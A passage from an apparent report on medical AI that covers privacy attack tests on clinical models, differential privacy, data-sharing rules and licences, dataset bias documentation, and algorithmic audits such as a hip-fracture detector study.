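Age alone never produced a positive prediction. The paper's counts of positive predictions fit its other figures only if they include just the correct ones. On that reading, when prompted with 50 codes, the model correctly predicted an infectious disease for 23 patients, substance abuse for 162 and a mental illness for 202, and made about 230 wrong predictions.

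These figures alone don't show that the model memorised patients, because a model that had memorised nobody would also do better with more codes, as a doctor would. A positive prediction of mental illness was right 72% of the time, which looks alarming for a diagnosis that 6% of patients have. But the table has no matching figures for patients outside the training data, which would have shown how much the model's success depended on having seen these particular people.

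An attacker with 50 codes already knows a great deal. A more typical attacker might have a newspaper story. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Washington State in which researchers used a sample of 81 news stories to find 35 patients in a hospital dataset. Such a story might supply an age, a date and an injury, which is closer to ten codes than to 50. With ten codes, EHRMamba2's correct predictions fell to 6, 49 and 8.

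Individual cases were hard to classify. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues call this meaningful reasoning, because such counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who briefly visited the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which the team counted as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt. But drinking is a common cause of falls, and an emergency doctor might well have suspected it too.

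The third test looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to summarise each record. The team trained a separate program to predict the sensitive diagnoses from these numbers alone, and its AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57. The test had worked well on a toy model built to memorise. The result is still less reassuring than it seems, because EHRMamba2 could predict the same diagnoses from the same 50 codes with an AUROC above 0.7. The information was therefore probably in its internal numbers, and the separate program failed to find it.

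The fourth test was membership inference. The team took 10,000 records, some from the training data and some not, and scored each one by the probability the model assigned to the record's least expected codes. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when the attacker had up to 1,024 codes from the record.

The last two tests looked for patients at particular risk. In one, the team changed the age in prompts that had led to a sensitive prediction. If the model had memorised the record of one 48-year-old, changing the age to 46 should make the prediction much less likely. In the toy model, a similar change cut the telltale output from 100% of continuations to about 2.5%. In the two EHRMamba2 cases described in most detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions changed little at nearby ages, which suggests that they came from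 general patterns. This evidence is limited, because an unusual series of codes could also lead a model to reproduce a memorised record, whatever age the prompt gives.

In the other test, the team prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, led to worrying predictions. Each code practically amounts to the sensitive diagnosis, so the model could make the prediction without having memorised a patient's record.

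The team also tested the model on patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC and are easier to identify, and found no memorised cases. The model made no positive predictions for this group, and its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.57, close to guessing. These results are good for the patients' privacy, but they also suggest that the model has learned little about illness in the very old, and a hospital using it would treat many people of that age.

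### Publishing invented patients instead

A hospital can also keep its model private and publish only the synthetic records it generates, which describe invented patients. Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work back from such records to the real ones. They trained four kinds of generative model on up to 21,057 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, using nine measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar. Each model produced 20,000 synthetic stays.

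The attacks relied on overfitting, in which a model follows its training examples too closely. An overfitted model produces synthetic patients who are unusually similar to real ones, so the attacker guesses that a person was in the training data if many synthetic records resemble theirs. Some attacks also used real records of other patients for comparison. When the models had trained on more than 500 records, no attack did better than chance. With fewer records, some attacks succeeded, particularly against a model called Diffusion-TS. Comparison records from other American hospitals worked as well as records from Boston, so an attacker doesn't need leaked records from the hospital that trained the model.

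The figure of 500 is less reliable than it seems, because some of the attacks were poor. As a check, the team ran the attacks on the actual training records as if they were synthetic. Two of the attacks could not recognise the training patients' measurements once there were more than 250 records, and a third had dropped to chance by 16,000. The failure of such an attack against synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of privacy. The other attacks passed the check, so their failures are better evidence.

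Membership inference failed in both studies, including against EHRMamba2, but the studies assume different attackers. Tonekaboni's attacker can query the model about one person and tries to learn a diagnosis, while Zhumagambetov's sees only a fixed set of synthetic patients. Zhumagambetov's team excluded attacks that seek a diagnosis, reasoning that the attacker would already have to know that the person is in the data. Some attackers may know this, such as a husband who drove his wife to the hospital.

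Neither study covers an attacker who has the model's weights. Zhumagambetov's team excluded such attacks as unrealistic, since an owner can easily avoid them by keeping the weights private. This exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that publishes only synthetic data, but the results don't apply to models that anyone can download. The team concludes that such synthetic data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can verify, but it plans to deposit its own synthetic patients under MIMIC-IV's data use agreement.

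### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy, which caps each person's influence on the training and adds noise, limits how far the two models in the tuberculosis example can differ. A smaller ε means a tighter limit. Apart from the small allowance for failure, ε also limits what an attacker can conclude about whether someone's record was in the training data:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

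An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore never be more certain than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table compares this protection with the resulting loss of accuracy in the simplest case, where a hospital adds noise to one published count of patients.

| ε | Greatest certainty an attacker can reach | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 patients |
| ln 2 (about 0.7) | 66.7% | 1.4 patients |
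| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 75% | 0.9 patients |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.1 patients |

Noise does the most damage to predictions for people with unusual conditions. An error of ten hardly matters if 5,000 patients have high blood pressure, but if 15 patients have a rare disease, the published count could easily be 5 or 25.

Protecting privacy is harder when training a neural network than when publishing one count, because the developer adjusts the weights thousands of times and each adjustment uses part of the same limit on privacy loss, ε. Under the simplest accounting, if 1,000 counts shared an ε of 1, each would get 0.001 and be off by 1,000 patients on average. Better accounting methods require much less noise, but developers still often choose a large ε to keep their models accurate.

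Zhumagambetov and colleagues cite a recommendation from Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, to set ε to 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3. They also describe an audit of synthetic financial data made with a claimed ε of 8. The data still contained real names, telephone numbers and email addresses from company filings.

A small ε can also be misleading if the developer calculates it for the wrong unit. Suppose the developer caps the influence of each hospital admission and reports an ε of 1. For a patient with 12 admissions in the data, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 12, which offers almost no protection. The sickest patients have the most admissions, so they would be the least protected.

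Zhumagambetov's team argues that adding noise to models like theirs, as differential privacy does, would make the synthetic data less useful without improving privacy, since the attacks already fail. They did not train any models this way, so the size of the loss is unknown. They also expect attacks to improve, and differential privacy would hold against attacks nobody has invented yet. For a model trained on hundreds of thousands of people with common illnesses, testing is probably enough. The choice is much harder for a model trained on a few hundred patients with a sensitive condition, because patients in small datasets most need the protection, but the noise also reduces accuracy most when there is little data.

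### NIH's rule on data derivatives

*Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a March 2025 NIH notice, classes generative AI models trained on the agency's controlled-access genetic data as data derivatives. A data derivative is made from restricted data and stays under the same restrictions. The notice explicitly includes the model's parameters, meaning its weights.

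Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* gives researchers the choice of deleting the model or renewing the project.

Under this rule, researchers who want to keep using a model must keep renewing their project, which also lets them keep the genetic data, even though the data are far more revealing than the model. Anyone who closes a project must delete the model, and other scientists can then no longer check its published results. Hospitals cannot use the model for ordinary care, because all their doctors would have to be approved users.

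The notice covers only generative models, although other models can also leak their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, contains the records themselves, so NIH's general ban on passing on its data would presumably cover it. It is less clear how the ban applies to an ordinary neural network that predicts a disease from someone's genes.

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months after the rule, called it a pause and asked for comments by 16 July on how large the risk is and which techniques reduce it. NIH also promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share their models.

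That guidance does not seem to have appeared. A draft policy from NIH (2025), published that December, would extend controlled access to many more kinds of data, but it contains no rule on trained models. In response, AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that lists NIH's AI policies, had no guidance on sharing models at the end of August 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the page still described a change due in May 2025 as upcoming.

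In April 2026, NIH updated its terms for developers, the people who build software and services around its data. *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) forbids them to sell data derivatives, or to share them without approval, and requires them to destroy all copies when they finish. Its examples of derivatives are genetic datasets and do not include models. Together with the 2025 notice, though, the terms make it hard for a developer to argue that a generative model is exempt.

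### PhysioNet and the European authorities

PhysioNet has a milder rule for MIMIC. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to treat any model made from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and to share it only on PhysioNet under MIMIC's own agreement. Researchers don't have to delete the model when their project ends, and thousands of credentialed users could download it if it is shared.

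These guidelines apply to anyone who wants to share a model, not only to people who submit work to the site, so they weaken the position of a start-up that sells a program trained on MIMIC. The start-up could still argue that "should" in a news item is advice and that it never signed a contract with that condition. MIT could reply that the guidelines show how it has interpreted the agreement since 2024. MIT could settle this by adding a sentence about models to the next version of the licence. Some data holders are stricter than NIH or PhysioNet. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, for example, bars researchers from exporting trained models at all.

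In the European Union, the main legal question is whether the model itself is personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model is not automatically anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data from it, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident, is insignificant. The national authorities judge each model separately and consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

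This matters for a company like AlgoDx, which could take only non-personal data out of a secure research environment under the European Health Data Space. If its model passes the test, the GDPR does not apply to the model. If it fails, everyone who holds a copy needs a legal basis, and a patient could ask to have their data erased from the model, which might mean retraining it.

The Board set no numerical threshold, so a developer can't know in advance which results will satisfy an authority. Tests like those on EHRMamba2 would help a developer who planned to let outsiders only send prompts, but they would not be enough for one who planned to publish the weights, because an attacker could then use methods the tests left out. American law has no equivalent test. HIPAA was written for records and does not mention trained models, so the main restrictions on a model trained on de-identified data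 come from contracts.

### Terms attached to released models

Developers who publish a medical model usually attach a licence. Many licences limit the model to research, which helps keep the promises made to the people whose records were used to train it. Others forbid clinical use until someone has tested the model or a regulator has authorised it, which protects the patients treated with its help. A licence may also ban particular uses, such as setting insurance prices, and require anyone who passes the model on to attach the same terms.

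Stanford's MOTOR model uses a patient's coded record to predict when diagnoses and other events are likely to occur. Its weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but users must first accept the EHRSHOT Credentialed Health Data License and supply a link proving that they have completed the research ethics course that PhysioNet requires. Hugging Face shows the same conditions for another of Stanford's health-record models.

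Stanford sets similar conditions for access to its models and its patient data. The EHRSHOT dataset covers 6,712 patients, but Stanford trained one of its released models on the records of 2.57 million. Nearly all of those records are unavailable to outsiders, who can get only the model trained on them.

Users of MOTOR must also agree not to conduct experiments with it that harm human subjects. This is the only condition on the download page that protects patients treated with the model's help, and it is hard to apply because researchers can't be sure in advance whether an experiment will cause harm. A researcher who tests a warning system on a ward may find months later that nurses relied on it and missed cases. Requiring researchers to test the model first without showing its output to staff would protect patients better.

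Google's terms for its health models, which include the MedGemma models for medical text and images, allow both research and commercial use. Anyone who distributes a model or a modified version must pass on Google's restrictions, and a company that builds a medical product is responsible for getting any authorisation the law requires. Google warns that the models' output should not directly guide diagnosis or treatment without independent checks. It leaves those checks to the company, which should know how doctors will use its product.

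John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language software, publishes models under a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-ND, together with its own acceptable use policy. These terms protect the company's sales at least as much as they protect patients. Anyone may copy a model and share it with credit, but not for commercial purposes, and businesses have to contact the company. Nobody may share a changed version, so a hospital that improves the model on its own patients' data can't give the result to another hospital.

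WangLab, a University of Toronto laboratory, offers its model of heart recordings, *ecg-fm-preprint*, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The name of one file indicates that the training data included recordings from MIMIC-IV. PhysioNet offers some of its heart recordings openly, so the file name does not show that anyone broke an agreement.

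### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Suppose a researcher downloads MOTOR and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on data from 300 patients at her own hospital. She gives the resulting model to a friend at a start-up, which sells the model's predictions to clinics.

The researcher accepted Stanford's terms, so Stanford could sue her or ask Hugging Face to block her account. Her friend never agreed to those terms. Stanford might claim that the start-up has infringed its copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a computer rather than a person produced them. Without copyright, Stanford would have a much weaker case against the friend or the start-up.

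Stanford would also have to find out that a model was derived from MOTOR. An exact copy is easy to recognise, but fine-tuning changes the weights. An expert could probably still see the connection by comparing the new weights with MOTOR's, if Stanford could get hold of them. But a start-up that runs the model on its own computers and sells only the predictions never has to show anyone the weights. It could also train a new model to imitate MOTOR's answers, which would make comparing weights useless.

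The 300 patients may face a greater privacy risk than the people whose records Stanford used. Zhumagambetov's attacks worked only on models trained with a few hundred records or fewer. That limit may not apply to MOTOR, which is a different model and would already have been trained on a much larger dataset. But the researcher should test for memorisation again after fine-tuning, because Stanford's earlier results would not show whether her own patients are safe.

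There seems to be no public case in which a court has enforced the licence of a medical model. NIH is in a stronger position than a university, at least with developers who accept its terms of access. The terms also bind the developer's institution, which must report a suspected violation within 24 hours. NIH can cut both off from all its controlled-access data, which could end a research programme, and it can ask a court for an injunction. However, an injunction can only order people to stop using or delete a model, and it won't affect copies that the court doesn't know about.

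Licences probably work best on hospitals and established companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. A large hospital is unlikely to buy a product if the seller can't show that it had the right to use the underlying model. The law also gives some support to a ban on clinical use, since a company generally needs authorisation to sell a diagnostic program, whatever the licence allows. Licences do least to stop someone who wants to attack the model in private to learn about the people whose records were used to train it, because no buyer or regulator will ask that person for a licence.

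### The case for open release

Withholding a model's weights protects the people whose records it was trained on, but it can expose the records of patients the model is used to treat. A hospital with its own copy can keep those records on site instead of sending them to whoever holds the weights.

Open release also lets outsiders look for faults. Tonekaboni and colleagues could test EHRMamba2 because they had access to its design and training data. They note that other released models were trained on private data, which rules out a direct check for memorisation. Outsiders who have the weights can still measure how well such a model works on their own patients. Hospitals with few records and little money benefit most from open release, because they could never train a large model themselves. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents its shared datasets and models as a step towards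 robust and accessible tools for researchers.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. If someone discovers a better attack in 2030, it will work on every copy of a model published in 2026. The owner of a model that runs on a central server can block the attack or switch the model off.

The risk a model adds depends on its training data. A model built from heart recordings that are already public adds little. Genetic data justify more caution because people can't change their genes and share many of them with their relatives. NIH therefore had good reason to start with a strict rule, but that reason weakens the longer the pause lasts without a test that a model could pass.

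Most hospital records fall between these cases. Stanford's approach suits them fairly well for research, because trained users can examine the model and Stanford has a list of people who accepted its terms. The approach doesn't help a small hospital that wants to use the model for ordinary care. For such hospitals, a developer could offer to release the weights fully once independent testers had attacked them directly and published the results, including those for the patients at greatest risk.

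## Documenting whom the training data represent

A medical model may fail some of the patients whose doctors rely on it, even if the hospital that supplied its training records shared them lawfully, vetted everyone who used them and kept them on a secure platform. These safeguards control who sees the records and for what purpose, but not which patients the records cover, how fully staff recorded each patient's illness, or what the developers chose as the right answer for the model to learn.

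### How a model comes to fail some patients

Training data sometimes include too few people from certain groups. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, cite a program for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because its training data had a sex imbalance. People who can't afford to travel to hospital have few or no records there. Developers may delete patients who fit neither of the two gender categories in a dataset. A small ethnic group may be included but recorded only as "other", so it can't be identified.

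Training data that match the patient population can still include too few people from a small group. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for medical AI, recommends "representative" training data. The sepsis program NAVOY was trained on data from MIMIC-III that included 405 septic stays. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a representative set of 405 stays would include only about eight from that group. To serve the group well, a developer may have to collect more of its records than its share of the population would suggest.

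Bias can also come from the labels, the answers that developers want the model to learn for each patient. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm for allocating healthcare resources used patients' past costs to estimate their need. Health services had historically spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one received $8,000 of care last year and the other, who struggled to get appointments, received $4,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second person as much less needy. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because it checks the predictions against those same costs.

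NAVOY's sepsis label has a similar weakness. Its developers counted a stay as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture close together. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in some group, the cases they miss enter the data as patients without sepsis, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct. Nothing published about NAVOY shows that this happened, but its accuracy figures could not rule it out.

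Instruments and local practices cause further errors. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, read too high in people with darker skin, so a model trained on these readings may underestimate how ill these patients are. A model can also learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Suppose one hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner and everyone else with a fixed one. A model could score well there by identifying which images came from the portable scanner, but it would flag healthy people as ill in a hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody.

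### Datasheets, model cards and STANDING Together

Documentation can warn later users about faults in a dataset, though it can't repair them. A datasheet records why a dataset was made, who is in it, how the data were collected and which uses to avoid. A model card gives a trained model's intended use, known limits and measured performance. Healthsheet adapts the datasheet for health data.

STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, England, drew on both kinds of datasheet to write recommendations about bias. Its organisers reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. They used the Delphi method, in which participants vote in repeated rounds and the organisers revise the items in response to comments. The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. A third, with 71, considered one late proposal. In June 2023, 26 people met in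 Birmingham to vote on 32 candidate items and kept 29.

The project reports input from more than 350 people in 58 countries, a count that includes people who reviewed the draft on its website. The online rounds eliminated no items, since the organisers would drop one only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. At the meeting, an item needed 70% support to stay, and three failed. The larger group therefore influenced the wording, but the 26 people at the meeting made all the cuts. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have accepted most items because they were tired. The result is an agreement among experts about good practice and does not show that models built this way harm fewer patients.

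Eighteen of the items are for people who publish datasets, and eleven are for people who use those datasets to develop or test medical AI. Three of the items show how the two parts fit together.

- **Groups in the dataset (item 1.2a).** Publishers should summarise which groups are present, and explain why they chose to describe those groups and how they sorted people into them. They should also point out any groups they know to be missing, with the reasons.
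- **Labels (item 1.3f).** Publishers should describe each label, including who decided to include it, who named it and how they produced it. They should flag labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on one person's discretion or use a stand-in like cost, and describe any attempt to reduce the bias.
- **Performance by group (item 2.2d).** Users should identify in advance the groups that a system might serve badly, then report its performance for each one, compared with the other groups and with everyone together. They should state how uncertain each figure is, and explain any figure they can't calculate because there are no data.

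These recommendations are voluntary unless a funder, journal or regulator requires them, though the EU's AI Act imposes its own data-governance duties. A publisher who can't meet an item is supposed to say so and explain why. This makes the recommendations workable for old datasets, but it also lets a publisher comply by writing "unknown" for many items. Even those answers would help a buyer choosing between two products.

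### What a statement of limits for MIMIC-IV would say

Tom Pollard of MIT, who helped build MIMIC, co-wrote the recommendations. Applying some of their main items to MIMIC-IV would produce a statement like this.

| Subject | What the statement would say |
|---|---|
| Origin | Staff recorded the data during routine care at one teaching hospital in Boston. A committee waived the need for patients' consent. |
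| Groups present and missing | The data include only adults, most of them recorded as white. The makers left out people on a list of those needing extra protection. People who rarely reach such a hospital are scarce. |
| Personal attributes | Race comes from admission records, and some entries are "unknown" or show that the patient declined to answer. The statement should give their share, and explain whether patients described themselves or staff did it for them. |
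| Changes over time | The records span more than a decade of changing practice. Dates are shifted, so users know only the approximate years in which each patient was treated. |
| Alterations | Ages over 89 are grouped, and underscores replace identifiers in the notes. |
| Measurement | Pulse oximeters probably overstated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. |
| Labels | Hospital staff assigned the diagnosis codes for billing, so a code is not proof of a disease. |

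A developer can already find several of these facts in MIMIC's own documentation, but explaining what follows from them is harder. For example, a developer who wants to predict deaths among patients in their nineties should know that the data don't show whether a patient was 91 or 99. One who wants to sell a product in rural India should know that the hospital in Boston could order far more laboratory tests than many rural Indian clinics can.

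A model trained on a narrow dataset can still work elsewhere. NAVOY was trained on data from Boston patients and performed reasonably well in Malmö, but the trial there was too small to show how well it worked for each group of patients.

A good statement about MIMIC would not be enough for NAVOY's buyers, because AlgoDx used only a small part of the database. It excluded patients who lacked any of the measurements it wanted. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so this filter may have favoured people who already looked ill. Under the recommendations, developers should document the data they actually used, including how they selected it.

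### How complete the documentation is

In practice, most publishers reveal much less than this. Alderman and colleagues summarise five earlier studies of health datasets in several areas of medicine. Most of the datasets came from a few countries, and their makers often recorded age, sex, ethnicity and similar attributes too poorly to show how well each group was represented. The problem is therefore partly poor record-keeping in hospitals, which publishers can't fix by filling in a better form.

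Publishers also have reasons to say little. Good documentation takes time that small teams may not have, and a company may regard a description of its training data as a trade secret. Alderman and colleagues want funders to pay for documentation, and argue that a company can publish a summary without sharing the data. A frank summary could still lose the company sales if competitors with equally narrow data don't disclose it, which is an argument for making everyone disclose the same facts.

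### The American rule on source attributes

The United States tried this for predictive tools in health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for vendors of such software, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's HTI-1 rule gave vendors until the end of 2024 to show users the "source attributes" of their predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts.

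There are 31 of these attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, whether it relies on demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. The regulation also covers which patients the developer included or excluded, how representative they were, and how relevant their data are to the setting where staff will use the tool. Vendors had to provide all this in plain language that users could access from within the software. They did not have to improve the data, so a vendor could disclose that a tool was trained on one hospital's patients and still sell it to other hospitals.

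In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop these requirements, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General (2026) responded with a letter comparing the source attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC released its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34, but it still ends the requirements to disclose source attributes for predictive tools and to manage those tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Vendors must disclose the attributes until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

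Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, lists ONC's reasons for it: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee such tools.

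Those commenters have the better argument. A nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about a training set, but a purchasing committee needs to read about it only once, before the tool reaches the ward. Counting how often clinicians open the card doesn't measure that benefit. ONC is right that nobody had shown the cards to help patients, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, which left little time to find out. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion cover the whole rule, so they don't show how much removing the cards would save.

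Hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand it again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Many of these tools also fall outside FDA review, so the rule against discrimination is the main federal safeguard. That rule binds hospitals more than vendors, so hospitals will have to check for discrimination in tools that vendors no longer have to describe.

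### When privacy rules remove the fields that a fairness check needs

Privacy rules in the United States remove only some of the demographic details that developers need to document and check whom their data represent. Some developers say the rules make this work impossible, but HIPAA's checklist of 18 identifiers to remove does not include race, ethnicity or sex. It does include most local geography, which researchers often use to estimate poverty. Data from a hospital that follows the checklist can therefore be used to compare men with women, but not to compare two neighbourhoods of the same town.

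Publishing patients' attributes can still put them at risk. Rare attributes can identify people, and in some countries a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Under STANDING Together item 1.2c, publishers should include whatever relevant attributes they have for each person, unless this could identify or endanger people, in which case they should give only totals for the whole dataset. They should also explain why any attributes are missing and highlight groups whose health is at risk for social reasons.

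Developers need demographic data for each patient, not just totals, to check how a model performs in different groups. If a publisher reveals only that 3% of patients are Asian, a developer learns that the group is small but can't measure how often the model misses sepsis in Asian patients. Deleting race from the records doesn't make the model fair. Alderman and colleagues cite research in which algorithms inferred patients' race without being trained to do so. A model can therefore still treat racial groups differently when the developer no longer has the data to detect it.

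It is better to keep the sensitive fields in a secure research environment and test the model there. The developer brings in the model, compares its predictions with the full records, and exports only the results for each group. This protects patients about as well as any other export of statistics, and it allows the testing by group that an audit depends on.

No method works well for measuring a model's performance in very small groups. Suppose a hospital has 20 septic patients from one minority and the model catches 16 of them. An output checker might withhold the number of missed cases because four is too small a count to release. The developer would learn little from the result anyway, because with so few patients the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If ten hospitals with similar results pooled their records in one environment, the model would have caught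 160 of 200 patients. The plausible range would narrow to 74% to 85%, and the count of 40 missed cases would be much safer to publish.

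## Auditing a medical AI system before clinical use

A medical algorithmic audit is a structured search for the ways a medical AI system can fail, the consequences for patients, and measures to address them. It includes comparing the model's accuracy across groups of patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues devised for organisations checking their own AI products. An auditor looks for the worst mistake the system could make, whereas an ordinary accuracy study measures how well it does on average.

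It makes sense to search separately for an AI system's errors because AI systems and doctors make different mistakes. Most errors doctors make in reading medical images come from overlooking something subtle or from stopping the search after finding one abnormality. A program examines the whole image every time, but it may have learned to recognise the wrong thing, such as the ink a surgeon drew around a suspicious mole. Liu and colleagues count a correct answer reached this way as an error too, because the next patient's mole may have no ink around it.

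### A hip-fracture detector with excellent results

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who co-wrote the framework, tried it on a program she and her colleagues had built to find hip fractures in X-rays. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that they trained the program on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips, picked at random from other patients in the emergency department. They used X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up, to establish which hips were fractured.

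Five radiologists read the same 400 images as the program. The program's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At its preset operating point of 0.62, the program found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, a better result than any of the radiologists achieved.

The scoring rule somewhat exaggerated the program's lead over the radiologists. The researchers counted a radiologist's answer as a fracture only if it was "definitely fracture", so "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as a miss, even though a radiologist who orders another scan has not really missed the fracture. When they counted "likely fracture" answers as positive too, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985.

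The team then tested the program on 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUROC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the same operating point the program missed ten of the 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. The table shows what each result would mean for 1,000 hips if 140 were fractured, about the proportion in Adelaide's emergency department.

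| Hospital and operating point | Fractures found | Fractures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 132 | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 105 | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford, 0.0001 | 136 | 4 | 105 |

The AUROC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every fracture at a new hospital scores 0.4 and every healthy hip scores 0.1. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a program that raises an alert at 0.62 would miss every fracture. The Stanford scores had shifted in a similar way, though less neatly. The researchers could restore the sensitivity by lowering the operating point to 0.0001, but this produced more false alarms. They chose that value after seeing the Stanford results, so it might do worse on new patients there.

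### From intended use to a ranked list of failures

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit by writing down what the system is for, who will use it and what it should improve. The hip-fracture program is meant to help emergency departments admit patients and operate on them sooner, with fewer unnecessary scans. It is not for hips with metal implants, which it detects and excludes. The researchers had to drop more than a quarter of the Adelaide hip images for this reason. The auditor also lists any outcomes so bad that they should never happen.

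Next the auditor maps the system and the clinical task around it. The auditor follows the data from the scanner to the score, then finds out what staff do before and after they see the score and which existing safeguards might catch a mistake. A missed fracture is less dangerous if a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour than if the patient goes home before the radiologist reads it.

The auditor then collects documents and data, including earlier evaluations, test cases with the system's answers, and a datasheet on the training data. Outsiders can rarely get the training records themselves. Liu and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle, because a model may make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on other data. They also think an auditor who can submit new cases and see the answers gets most of the benefit of having the code.

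An auditor without the training records can probably still find failures in new patients, but has to take the developer's word that no test patient was also in the training data, and can't check the labels. Poor record-keeping can be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, point out that nobody can test whether a model works on different scanners if the hospital did not record which scanner it used. The Adelaide researchers had this problem with their own data, which did not include the scanner model or patients' race and ethnicity.

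Auditors rank possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. They score each failure for how often it might happen, how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to notice, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes examples.

| Cause of failure | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of noticing | Risk priority number |
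|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A person misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| The input is unsuitable | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

These scores are matters of judgement, and if another team gave the first failure a 2 for frequency, its number would drop from 240 to 160. Multiplying the scores also makes very different risks look alike. On the hip-fracture auditors' scale of 1 to 4 for severity and frequency, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most twice a year gets the same product as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for it, though it helps auditors decide what to test first.

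### Three kinds of test

In exploratory error analysis, the auditor examines every mistake and looks for a pattern. The hip-fracture program made ten mistakes on the 400 test images, and several involved unusual bones. The auditors went back through the images and found six hips with either a badly deformed femoral head or Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The program got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

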